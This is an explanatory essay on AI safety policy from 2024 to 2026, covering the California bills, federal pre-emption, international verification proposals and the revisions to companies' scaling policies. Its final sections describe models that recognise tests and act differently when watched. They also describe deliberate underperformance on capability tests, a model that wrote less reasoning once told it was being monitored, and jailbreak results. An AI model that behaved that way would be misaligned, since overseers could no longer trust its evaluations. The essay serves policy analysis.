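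The point about small models is a valid criticism of compute thresholds but a weak reason for a veto, because the obvious remedy is to cover more models, which nobody in the dispute wanted. Alexander wrote that the constituency for rejecting the bill on this ground was "zero". The objection about high-risk uses is also a poor fit for the bill's purpose. Zvi Mowshowitz argued on his blog, thezvi, that restrictions on use can't be enforced once a dangerous model exists, since a terrorist will not apply for approval of an application.

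Newsom's later conduct is better evidence. A year after the veto he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the vetoed bill and puts most of its duties only on companies with very large revenues. So he did not object to size as such. The two decisions could still be consistent, because SB 53 imposes much lighter duties than the vetoed bill, and Heim and Koessler had argued that a measure as crude as compute should trigger only light ones. But Newsom's veto message did not make that argument.

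Alexander blames lobbying by wealthy investors, above all Ron Conway, a major donor to the governor. His account relies on anonymous sources from the losing side, and opposition from Nancy Pelosi and other senior Democrats would have given Newsom enough reason to hesitate. It is unclear which pressure mattered most.

### What the losers took from it

Wiener immediately responded that the companies now faced no binding restrictions, given "continuing paralysis" in Congress, according to Legal Dive. Supporters then considered two ways to get a law. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked whether people worried about extinction should join unions, actors and critics of disinformation behind a much broader bill. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed SB 1047, urged supporters to split that bill and seek agreement on audits, whistleblower protection or transparency one at a time.

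In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (2025), Anton Leicht argued that the AI safety movement should stay out of fights over state laws, which he warned would gain it little and make it enemies. Experts' positions on SB 1047 were now public, so officials no longer treated safety researchers as neutral. Leicht called victories in the states "politically poisoned wins" because opponents would blame the movement for every unpopular clause in a state's AI law.

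Wiener's approach to SB 53 was close to what Ball had advised, though Ball may not have influenced it. The bill began in early 2025 with only the whistleblower protections and CalCompute. The expert group that Newsom had appointed at the time of the veto, with Li among its leaders, then published a report that stressed transparency. Wiener added transparency requirements the following month, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, he also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

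### From precautions to disclosure and audits

| Bill | Coverage | Main duty | Enforcement and start |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, vetoed 2024 | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm; keep a protocol, shutdown ability and yearly audits | Attorney General could seek penalties, damages and court orders; audits and penalties from January 2026 |
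| SB 53, California, 2025 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on each new model; report serious incidents | Attorney General; up to $1 million per violation; in force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York, signed December 2025 | Close to SB 53 after amendments | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Attorney General; up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations; starts January 2027 |
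| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | Frontier developers | Transparency about safety practices, the core it shares with the California and New York laws | Passed the legislature by June 2026 |
| SB 813, California, proposed 2025 | Developers that volunteer | Let a private body approved by the state certify their safety practices | Certified developers would gain a defense in injury lawsuits; not law by the end of 2025 |
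| AB 1405, California, proposed 2025 | Auditors of AI systems | Enroll with the state and stay independent of the companies they audit | Public register and a channel for complaints, planned for 2027; not law by the end of 2025 |

SB 1047 would have required developers to prevent unreasonable risk and exposed them to lawsuits if they failed. SB 53 instead requires them to state how they handle catastrophic risk and to do what they said. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that SB 53 creates no liability for downstream harm. In that respect it is weaker than what Anthropic had offered in July 2024, when the company was willing to share liability after a catastrophe.

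SB 53 fixes one fault of the scaling policies. In 2024 Anthropic observed that nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its safety plan or test results. Now a company can be fined for making false statements or failing to follow its plan. It may still rewrite the plan if it publishes the change and its reasons.

Disclosure leaves companies to judge their own work, and audits are the usual remedy. But it is unclear who should qualify as an auditor and why a company would hire a strict one. AB 1405 proposed rules for auditors. SB 813 resembled the regulatory markets that Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark had proposed, and offered certified developers protection in court.

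Proposals for outside checks returned in June 2026, this time with support from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that had been most divided over SB 1047. OpenAI proposed that large developers hire an independent auditor every year, and Anthropic proposed that they have an independent evaluator review their tests. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security + Technology, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's plan would have the auditor test whether a company followed its own framework, not whether its public report was complete or its redactions justified.

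### Pre-emption

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have pre-empted most state AI laws by banning states from enforcing them for ten years. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal money for broadband. On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. Governors of both parties and campaigners for children's safety and for musicians had objected to the ban. People worried about extinction were a small part of that coalition, so the vote was far more a defense of states' powers than an endorsement of laws like SB 53.

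In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States on the list could lose some broadband funding. The order could not cancel state laws itself, so they stayed in force unless a court or Congress overrode them. Later that month New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act after negotiating changes that weakened it and brought it closer to California's law. Industry donors put money into super PACs, political committees with no limit on spending, for the 2026 midterms.

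Some people offered opponents of state AI laws a trade. In late 2025, Ball proposed in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* that Congress require companies that spent heavily on AI research to explain how they test for and reduce frontier risks. Companies with widely used language models would have to publish how they intend their models to behave, including any changes for children. In return, states would be barred for three years from passing laws aimed at AI developers on pricing, discrimination, mental health or disclosure. General laws on negligence, privacy and civil rights would still apply, and the federal disclosure duties would outlast the ban.

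Ball's proposal would have required a moderate concession from safety advocates. Its first duty resembled SB 53, but they would have lost the option of stricter state disclosure laws for three years. Whether that matters depends on how fast AI advances. Someone who expected the decisive period to fall within those three years would have thought the concession too large.

OpenAI's June 2026 plan asked for something similar on a larger scale, under the name "reverse federalism". Congress would adopt the common elements of the California, New York and Illinois texts, add a mandatory federal evaluation before release, and then pre-empt the states on the same risks. Khan warned that if Congress acted before the federal evaluator was ready, there would be no working rules. Congress can pre-empt state law in a day, but there are no agreed ways to measure loss of control or AI-driven AI research.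 The evaluator also could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline the company could go ahead.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of its own legislative framework published eight days later, opposed pre-emption unless the federal law was at least as strong as the framework. Even then, states would keep their powers over other matters, such as child safety.

### Amodei's larger request

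In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published with the framework, Dario Amodei explained why safety advocates had asked for so little. Transparency laws, chip controls and data on jobs were meant to preserve options and help the world see what was coming. He wrote that they were not enough, but "felt like all that was possible". His second reason was that nobody in 2023 or 2024 knew exactly what form the risks would take, so early rules might have missed the real dangers. He had learned from Anthropic's own scaling policy that requirements that matter little can take up most of the effort.

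He thought this had changed with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. He now wanted a system like the one for aircraft:

- Qualified outsiders would test each covered model for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.
- The government could block or reverse a release that posed an unacceptable risk in those areas, with safeguards against political favoritism.
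- Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

The framework would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, but only if the developer has more than $500 million in AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion on AI research. DeepSeek's V3 would still have fallen below the compute threshold.

Anthropic's claim about what was possible fits 2025 better than 2024, when both houses of California's legislature passed a bill that included mandatory audits and a ban on unreasonably risky releases. Anthropic had spent that summer asking for a weaker bill. Anthropic's second reason is better documented. In its August 2024 letter, the company predicted that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, and Amodei called for them 22 months later. The earlier prediction makes the later explanation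 more believable, although Anthropic sells the model in question and so has reason to stress how powerful it is.

### Whether incumbents write the rules

In 2024 critics called SB 1047 a plot by the big AI companies to shut out competitors. That was hard to believe, since OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. But the companies' influence did make the later law, SB 53, lighter and closer to what they were already doing. In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic asked lawmakers to let each company choose the content of its protocols, limit enforcement mostly to whether companies were honest, and allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents. SB 53 includes all three.

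Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that the older accusation that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance would return in 2026. Revenue and spending thresholds protect startups only until they grow large enough to cross them. Khan compared the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's plan to a tollbooth for startups entering the frontier, and thought the effect would depend on where the threshold was set and who paid. She also worried that an agency free to update its own standards would listen most to the companies with the most technical knowledge. She proposed instead that government acquire the staff and access to run evaluations itself, which might be manageable with only about five frontier developers to cover.

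### Defeat or Washington

Inaction in Congress explains the move to the states better than hostility from the White House does. Wiener introduced SB 1047 almost a year before Trump took office, while a friendlier administration was running its own AI safety institute. In August 2024, Anthropic justified state regulation on the grounds that federal action might not come in time. After January 2025 the federal route looked even less promising, and advocates who might have gone back to Congress put their effort into state laws and then into protecting them from pre-emption.

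After SB 1047 was defeated, Wiener removed or softened nearly every part that opponents had attacked, waited for the governor's own experts to report, and got the resulting bill, SB 53, signed into law. Advocates learned mostly what a governor would sign. Nobody had tested whether liability or mandated precautions would make AI safer, since SB 1047 never took effect. Within months of SB 53 coming into force, once Mythos had made officials more willing to listen, Anthropic asked for binding tests and a power to block releases, which suggests that advocates had not concluded that disclosure was the better tool.

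## International institutions, 2023–2026

California can regulate a foreign developer that sells to Californians, but it can't send inspectors to a data center in China. From 2023, many people in the safety community hoped an international body could. Six days after Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, he, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed a global one in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They expected that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

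The new agency would cover any project above a threshold of capability or compute. It could inspect AI systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how they released their models. Companies would first adopt parts of this regime voluntarily, and countries would then write it into law. The three also suggested merging the leading projects into one run by major governments, or agreeing on a yearly limit to growth in capability. They thought stopping superintelligence would take something like global surveillance, and that even this might fail.

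### Four kinds of institution

Two months later, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) listed eight functions that international bodies might perform and grouped them into four institutions. Its 11 co-authors included Yoshua Bengio, Miles Brundage, Allan Dafoe and Gillian Hadfield.

| Institution | What it would do | Existing model | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
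| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what experts agree on about risks and benefits | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Little research to assess; political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance | The IAEA; the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO | Persuading states to join; keeping up with the technology |
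| Frontier AI Collaborative | Build or buy advanced AI and share it with countries that lack it | Gavi, which funds vaccines for poorer countries | Spreading dangerous abilities along with useful ones |
| AI Safety Project | Give leading researchers compute and models for safety research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Getting access to companies' models; drawing safety staff away from those companies |

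The commission is the easiest to start, because experts can write a report without any state giving up power. But in 2023 it would have had little research on the risks of advanced AI to draw on, whereas the most recent IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 papers.

### Inspectors

IAEA inspectors measure the nuclear material at declared sites, install cameras and seals, and compare what they find with a country's records. AI chips share some useful properties with enriched uranium, since few firms make them and a large training run needs a large site. *Verification of frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, therefore calls compute one of the most promising areas for checking what developers do.

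But counting chips reveals less than measuring uranium. A bomb needs uranium enriched well beyond the level most power plants use, while the same chips can run a customer-service chatbot or train a prohibited model. An inspector would have to find out what the chips were computing without learning company or military secrets. Belfield describes a possible method in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't return a solution in time, it may be in use for an unreported training run. The auditor learns nothing else about the work, but the method can't detect a chip the auditor doesn't know about. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when Iraq ran a secret weapons program while they visited its declared sites.

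Monitoring could also be less intrusive. States could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement, or an agency could check each country's regulations, as ICAO does for aviation. Ho and colleagues expected agreement to become harder as monitoring became more intrusive. They pointed out that governments struggled to negotiate verification for the Chemical Weapons Convention and failed to agree on it for the Biological Weapons Convention.

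The IAEA is also a poor precedent because the five nuclear powers recognized by treaty accept inspections only voluntarily, at sites they choose. An AI agency that gave the leading powers the same exemption would leave out most of the companies it was created to monitor.

### A joint laboratory

European governments founded CERN in 1954 to share the cost of particle accelerators that few of them could afford alone. The same reason applies to AI, since Belfield expected training runs to cost tens of billions of dollars if trends continued. CERN's practice of publishing its results suits AI less well, because those results have little direct military or commercial value, whereas any member could profit from a copy of an advanced AI model.

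A laboratory that did only safety research would not need inspectors, though companies would have to let it study their models. Belfield described a more ambitious version, in which the United States, its allies and private companies build frontier AI together and gradually absorb other projects. If the joint laboratory is meant to end a race, its members need proof that nobody is training a rival model elsewhere, so it would need the inspection agency too.

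### Chips in return for inspection

Belfield proposed selling the best chips only to countries that accept inspections. His proposal adapts the bargain of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. He would start with a registry of chips, add random audits, and later build security features into the chips themselves. Ho and colleagues suggested that governments could also refuse AI products from countries outside such a system, as many refuse flights from places that ICAO has not certified.

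The bargain depends on concentrated supply, which AI has, and on the material staying necessary, where the comparison is weaker. The amount of uranium needed for a simple bomb has stayed about the same for decades, but better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of AI performance. Controlling chips could therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability but probably not prevent it, and a stolen model would spread even faster.

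### Bletchley and Seoul

Governments adopted the parts of these proposals that required the least of them. In November 2023, Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where the United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration acknowledging that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes to test these models. The British government also asked Bengio to lead an international scientific report, which amounts to a small version of the commission in Ho and colleagues' plan. The first full edition, written by 96 experts, came out in January 2025. Like the IPCC's reports, it assessed the evidence without recommending policies.

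At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and ten countries and the EU agreed to form a network of their AI safety institutes. The network first met in San Francisco that November, without China. Belfield hoped it would grow into an inspection agency, first by running joint evaluations and eventually by trying out data center inspections. But the institutes had no power to enter a company's premises, and relied on OpenAI and Anthropic to let the British and American institutes test o1 and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

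### Paris and New Delhi

France hosted the next summit in February 2025, called it the AI Action Summit, and gave more of the agenda to investment, jobs and public-interest AI. About 60 countries, including China, signed the final declaration. The United States, three weeks into Donald Trump's second term, refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

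Britain also refused to sign, but gave nearly the opposite reason. It said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. Some people in the safety community disliked the declaration for similar reasons, and Dario Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity. The two refusals are therefore poor evidence that both countries rejected safety, though Britain may also have wanted to stay close to Washington.

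Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on crime and national security rather than bias or freedom of speech. In June, the US Commerce Department renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

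India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 was mainly about development and wider access to AI. The United States and Britain endorsed its declaration, which committed them to little. The head of the American delegation told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. That month the UN General Assembly appointed a scientific panel on AI with 40 members, over American objections.

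### What the institutes still do

The institutes kept more of their safety work than their new names suggest. The British one still tests whether models could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and whether humans could lose control of them. Its December 2025 report describes a search for "universal jailbreaks", techniques that get a model to answer almost any forbidden question in a field. In biology, the institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to break one model's safeguards and more than seven hours for another released six months later. They eventually broke the safeguards of every system they tested. Companies can use such results to estimate how much effort an attacker would need, but they still decide whether to release their models.

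CAISI has also kept testing models, with more attention to foreign rivals. In September 2025 it found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. Other researchers can try to repeat the test, so its political usefulness is not a reason to dismiss it. But China would be unlikely to accept CAISI as a neutral inspector, because the agency advertises American superiority.

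### Sabotage or a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, relied on deterrence instead of institutions. They argued that rivals would sabotage a state close to dominance through AI, first with cyberattacks on its training runs and, if necessary, with strikes on data centers. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Fear of sabotage would stop states from racing, and states would monitor each other through ordinary spying instead of inspections.

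Deterrence works best when both sides can recognize what triggers a response. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but experts may disagree about whether an AI project has become dangerous. A state might strike a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Spies can also miss progress that comes from better algorithms rather than a new building. By November 2026 Wang had become Meta's chief AI officer, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes an essay in which he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a vastly more capable superintelligence.

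The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that had warned about superintelligence for two decades, drafted a full treaty in late 2025. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, less than a third of what DeepSeek's V3 used, and monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Sixteen H100s at 35 percent utilization would need more than five years to reach 10^24 operations, so evading the ban would take many hidden clusters working together. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, which could make the limit obsolete. MIRI's researchers conceded that their plan would give up useful AI and the American lead, but they accepted these losses because they thought the AI race would probably end in catastrophe.

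### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a less restrictive plan in July 2026. "AI 2040: Plan A" is a year-by-year scenario that recommends government actions rather than predicting them. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, while less powerful AI roughly doubles the economy every year.

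The two governments begin by controlling new chips, which is feasible because few factories make them. They then trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity use of large data centers. All the chips they find go into licensed sites, where auditors from the other country install monitoring equipment. Each side could also destroy the other's compute, but would lose its own as a result. The governments then raise a shared ceiling on AI capability, pausing in the mid-2030s at the level of the best human experts so that these systems can help with safety research.

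The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Alexander wrote some of the scenario's text and had recommended grants to groups developing the monitoring technology. If a country had 2 million chips as fast as the H100, it could hide the remaining 1.5 percent, or 30,000 chips. In a year, at 35 percent utilization, these would perform about 3.3 × 10^26 operations, nearly a hundred times as many as V3 took. The scenario's forecasters calculate that a secret project on this scale would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, which is one reason they limit the deal's length.

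That calculation could fail if someone discovered a much more efficient way to train AI. A reader of the project's announcement raised this objection and wanted to stop researchers from sharing such discoveries. Kokotajlo worried that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. His plan slows work on algorithms but requires research to be open, so that neither government can hide a breakthrough.

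The 98.5 percent estimate is also hard to trust because outside researchers could estimate the scale of chip smuggling in 2024 only very roughly. Plan A would have access to company records and Chinese cooperation, which those researchers lacked, but China's records would be the hardest to check.

Even with perfect monitoring, the United States and China would still have to decide what to forbid. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique posted on an AI safety forum, discusses a scene in which Chinese and American regulators disagree about a new training method and their presidents settle it with threats. The critic doubted that either country would put its economy at risk without agreed rules for such disputes. A member of the Plan A team replied that even an unstructured deal would be better than none, and that they would adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. The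 critic also doubted that China, perhaps eight months behind the United States, would feel it needed a deal, and feared that governments would use the monitoring equipment to read what ordinary people asked their AI systems.

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms that would attract China, such as time to catch up and access to algorithms, are the ones Washington would reject. This seems the more serious objection, because better monitoring would not make those terms more acceptable.

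### The US–China dialogue

In late September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI and to create a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls them an "AI Dialogue". Officials from the two countries had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and six months later Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

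On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. China's account of the meeting included a pledge of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Neither government appears to have announced a formal session of the dialogue by the end of November.

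Bessent later said that the presidents had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions. VOA found no mention of this in the written statements. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In Shenzhen, Trump also repeated his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

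### A change of government and an unsolved problem

The summits lost their focus on catastrophic risk mainly because governments changed their priorities. Ho and colleagues had described the difficulty of verification four months before Bletchley, and governments still pursued the lighter measures. Vance and Lutnick did not cite that difficulty when they turned away from safety. No agency had tried to inspect a data center, so there were no failed inspections to learn from. The summits were also vulnerable because each host could choose the agenda, and France and India had different priorities from Britain.

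Trump agreed to the dialogue with China less than two years after his administration rejected the Paris declaration, so the change of president doesn't explain the revival. ChinaTechNews reported that the announcement followed weeks of growing calls for stricter regulation from prominent people in technology and politics. Those calls may have helped make talks with China acceptable in Washington, although inspections were still a long way off.

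While governments showed little interest, the safety community worked on verification. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on MIRI's website, describes monitoring equipment that could be added to existing data centers and would keep confidential data inside the building. This is a more specific way to protect secrets than anyone had in 2023, but it is still only a design, and its author wants critics to look for flaws on paper before anyone tests it in a laboratory. Alexander expects the technology in Plan A to take one or two years to develop. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026) calls for faster development of such tools so that countries that distrust each other can make agreements.

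The dialogue uses none of this technology. An incident-reporting channel works only if each government chooses to report incidents, including those in its own military projects.

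## How scaling policies held up, 2025–2026

An if-then commitment requires little of a company until one of its models meets the condition. Models began to do so in 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI then had to decide whether to keep their promises.

### Safeguards that companies applied

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its level 3 safeguards (ASL-3) to Claude Opus 4, then its strongest model. It used classifiers, separate programs that read users' requests and the model's answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It also tightened security against theft by criminals and other non-state groups.

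Anthropic had not shown that Opus 4 could help a novice make such a weapon, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to act as if a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was well below it. Anthropic (2026) concluded that the policy had pushed it to build stronger safeguards at reasonable cost. The company was judging its own policy, but the British institute's finding that its experts took far longer to jailbreak newer models is consistent with stronger safeguards.

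OpenAI was similarly cautious. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, as having "high" capability in biology without firm proof that the model had reached that level. In February 2026 it did the same in cybersecurity for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

Anthropic also adjusted its rules. In its first yearly review, Anthropic (2026) found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and left basic prompting techniques out of others. In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin it had promised. It then removed the margin, saying nobody could yet calculate one reliably, and doubled the testing interval to six months. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the next level's tests before developing models at the current level. In May, shortly before it activated ASL-3, it decided that ASL-3 security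 need not stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic published each change with a reason, and each change made the policy easier to follow.

### Exceptions for careless rivals

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It cut the four risk levels to two, high and critical, and stopped tracking persuasion as a risk. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

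80,000 Hours (2026) cited this clause as a sign that companies had begun to write competition into their own rules. Anthropic had made a similar exception in a footnote six months earlier. The company said it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones, because the extra risk from its own models "would be small".

Whether the extra risk is small depends on the type of danger. Suppose five companies each have an independent 2 percent chance of losing control of an AI system with catastrophic results. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.6 percent. If one company stops, the chance falls to 7.8 percent, a reduction of nearly a fifth. The benefit disappears only if that company's customers and researchers move to a rival and make it more dangerous. Stopping does less to prevent misuse, because a terrorist refused by one model can use another. The exception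 is therefore much easier to defend for biological weapons than for loss of control.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 3.0. The previous version described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept risks acceptable. In the new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to delay a dangerous model if the company is ahead of its competitors, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

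| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for future models | Required before Anthropic trains or releases a model that needs them | ASL-3 protections stay; most stronger measures become goals or recommendations to the whole industry |
| If safeguards are not ready | Use equally strong interim measures; failing that, withdraw the model or delete its weights, and pause training of models as capable | Delay if Anthropic has a significant lead, or if every close competitor has strong safeguards and Anthropic does not |
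| Careless competitors | Anthropic might lower its requirements | Anthropic has no duty to delay |
| Theft by governments | Protection required at the highest thresholds | Protection recommended to the industry |
| Reporting | Summaries of test results and safeguards when Anthropic releases a model | A report on overall risk every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

The new pledge to delay also covers fewer models. It applies only to "highly capable" ones, which Anthropic defines for now as models able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. A model that helped experts design a new biological weapon would not trigger the pledge unless it also sped up AI progress that much. For models that pose this weapons risk, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

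According to Williams and Freund of GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if its competitors were careless. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will raise them if its competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund at first disliked the revision, mainly because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept. They also saw value in the new reports, which cover some models the company uses only internally, although Anthropic still does most of the judging itself.

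After readers complained that the text was unclear, Anthropic added in April that it could pause in other circumstances too. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company says it "would strongly consider" doing so. This leaves the decision to the company's judgment, which the original commitment was meant to constrain.

### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic's main argument concerns collective action. If it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that:

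- tests had not shown clearly whether models had crossed the thresholds, which weakened the case for action by governments and other companies;
- politicians had turned toward competitiveness and growth, and safety had made little progress at the federal level;
- one company could not meet the highest requirements alone. The research institute RAND had judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

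Williams and Freund mention a further reason, that the old rules discouraged honest assessments. A company that declared a model over a high threshold might have to stop work, so it had an incentive to find that the model was below it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said he had felt this pressure but did not think it had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

The political argument explains the timing poorly. Karnofsky himself said the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery, and that he had pushed for the change for about a year. Anthropic also acknowledges suspecting in 2023 that one company could not meet the later requirements alone. By 2026 those requirements were much closer. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach the higher thresholds within two years. OpenAI had dropped its profit cap at a similar point.

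Outsiders should therefore give more weight to the reasons they can check, and the trouble with the tests is the easiest to check. Anthropic's reasons could still be true, since a company can learn that a promise is badly designed because keeping it is about to become burdensome.

### Tests that stopped giving answers

By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer point to failed tests as strong evidence that the risk was low. But good written answers do not prove that the risk is high, so Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial. The results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before the trials end.

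Anthropic called cases where test results were hard to interpret a "zone of ambiguity". Its rule was to assume the worst in such cases, which worked for ASL-3 because the safeguards were feasible. At the next level, the same rule could have required a long pause because of a test that nobody could interpret.

The thresholds for AI research ability caused similar trouble. The 2025 policy's early checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, and a model below it was clearly below the thresholds for automating AI research. METR has since estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about 12 hours. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the first threshold, full automation of an entry-level researcher's work, but acknowledged that such judgments were becoming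 harder and more subjective. In May, METR said its estimates were unreliable above 16 hours because its tests contained too few tasks that long.

Anthropic then had to revise the replacement threshold twice in five months. In April it explained that it meant a doubling in the pace of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity. In July it excluded cases where AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays level. This is a reasonable definition of runaway improvement, but Anthropic's models could do much of the company's research and still fall below the threshold.

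Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, undermines tests in another way. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use. The best model would pick out the test about 83 percent of the time if shown one of each, compared with 92 percent for the human judges.

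Suppose a model breaks rules in 10 percent of real tasks but never when it recognizes a test. Testers will see a rate of 5 percent if it recognizes half of its tests and 1 percent if it recognizes nine in ten, although the model is equally dangerous in both cases. A model could also fail a capability test on purpose, and its developer would then set safeguards that are too weak.

According to 80,000 Hours, researchers found that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, could tell about half the time that they were testing it. When they told Astra that someone was reading its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering, it wrote much less. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

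### What the policies were for

The second part of *Have we already lost?*, written in early 2026, concludes that scaling policies are unlikely to work as originally envisioned, with companies halting when they find dangerous capabilities. It notes that many companies' policies never mention withdrawing a model, that xAI had plausibly already broken its own policy, and that even Anthropic had loosened the rules it pioneered. The essay's other reasons for pessimism include faster AI progress, disappointing technical research and a hostile US administration.

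Karnofsky, who also worked with METR on the first proposal, remembers its purpose differently. He says a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. He wanted policies to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. The ASL-3 safeguards are good evidence that the policies achieved the first goal, and California's SB 53, which requires published frameworks, is partial evidence for the second.

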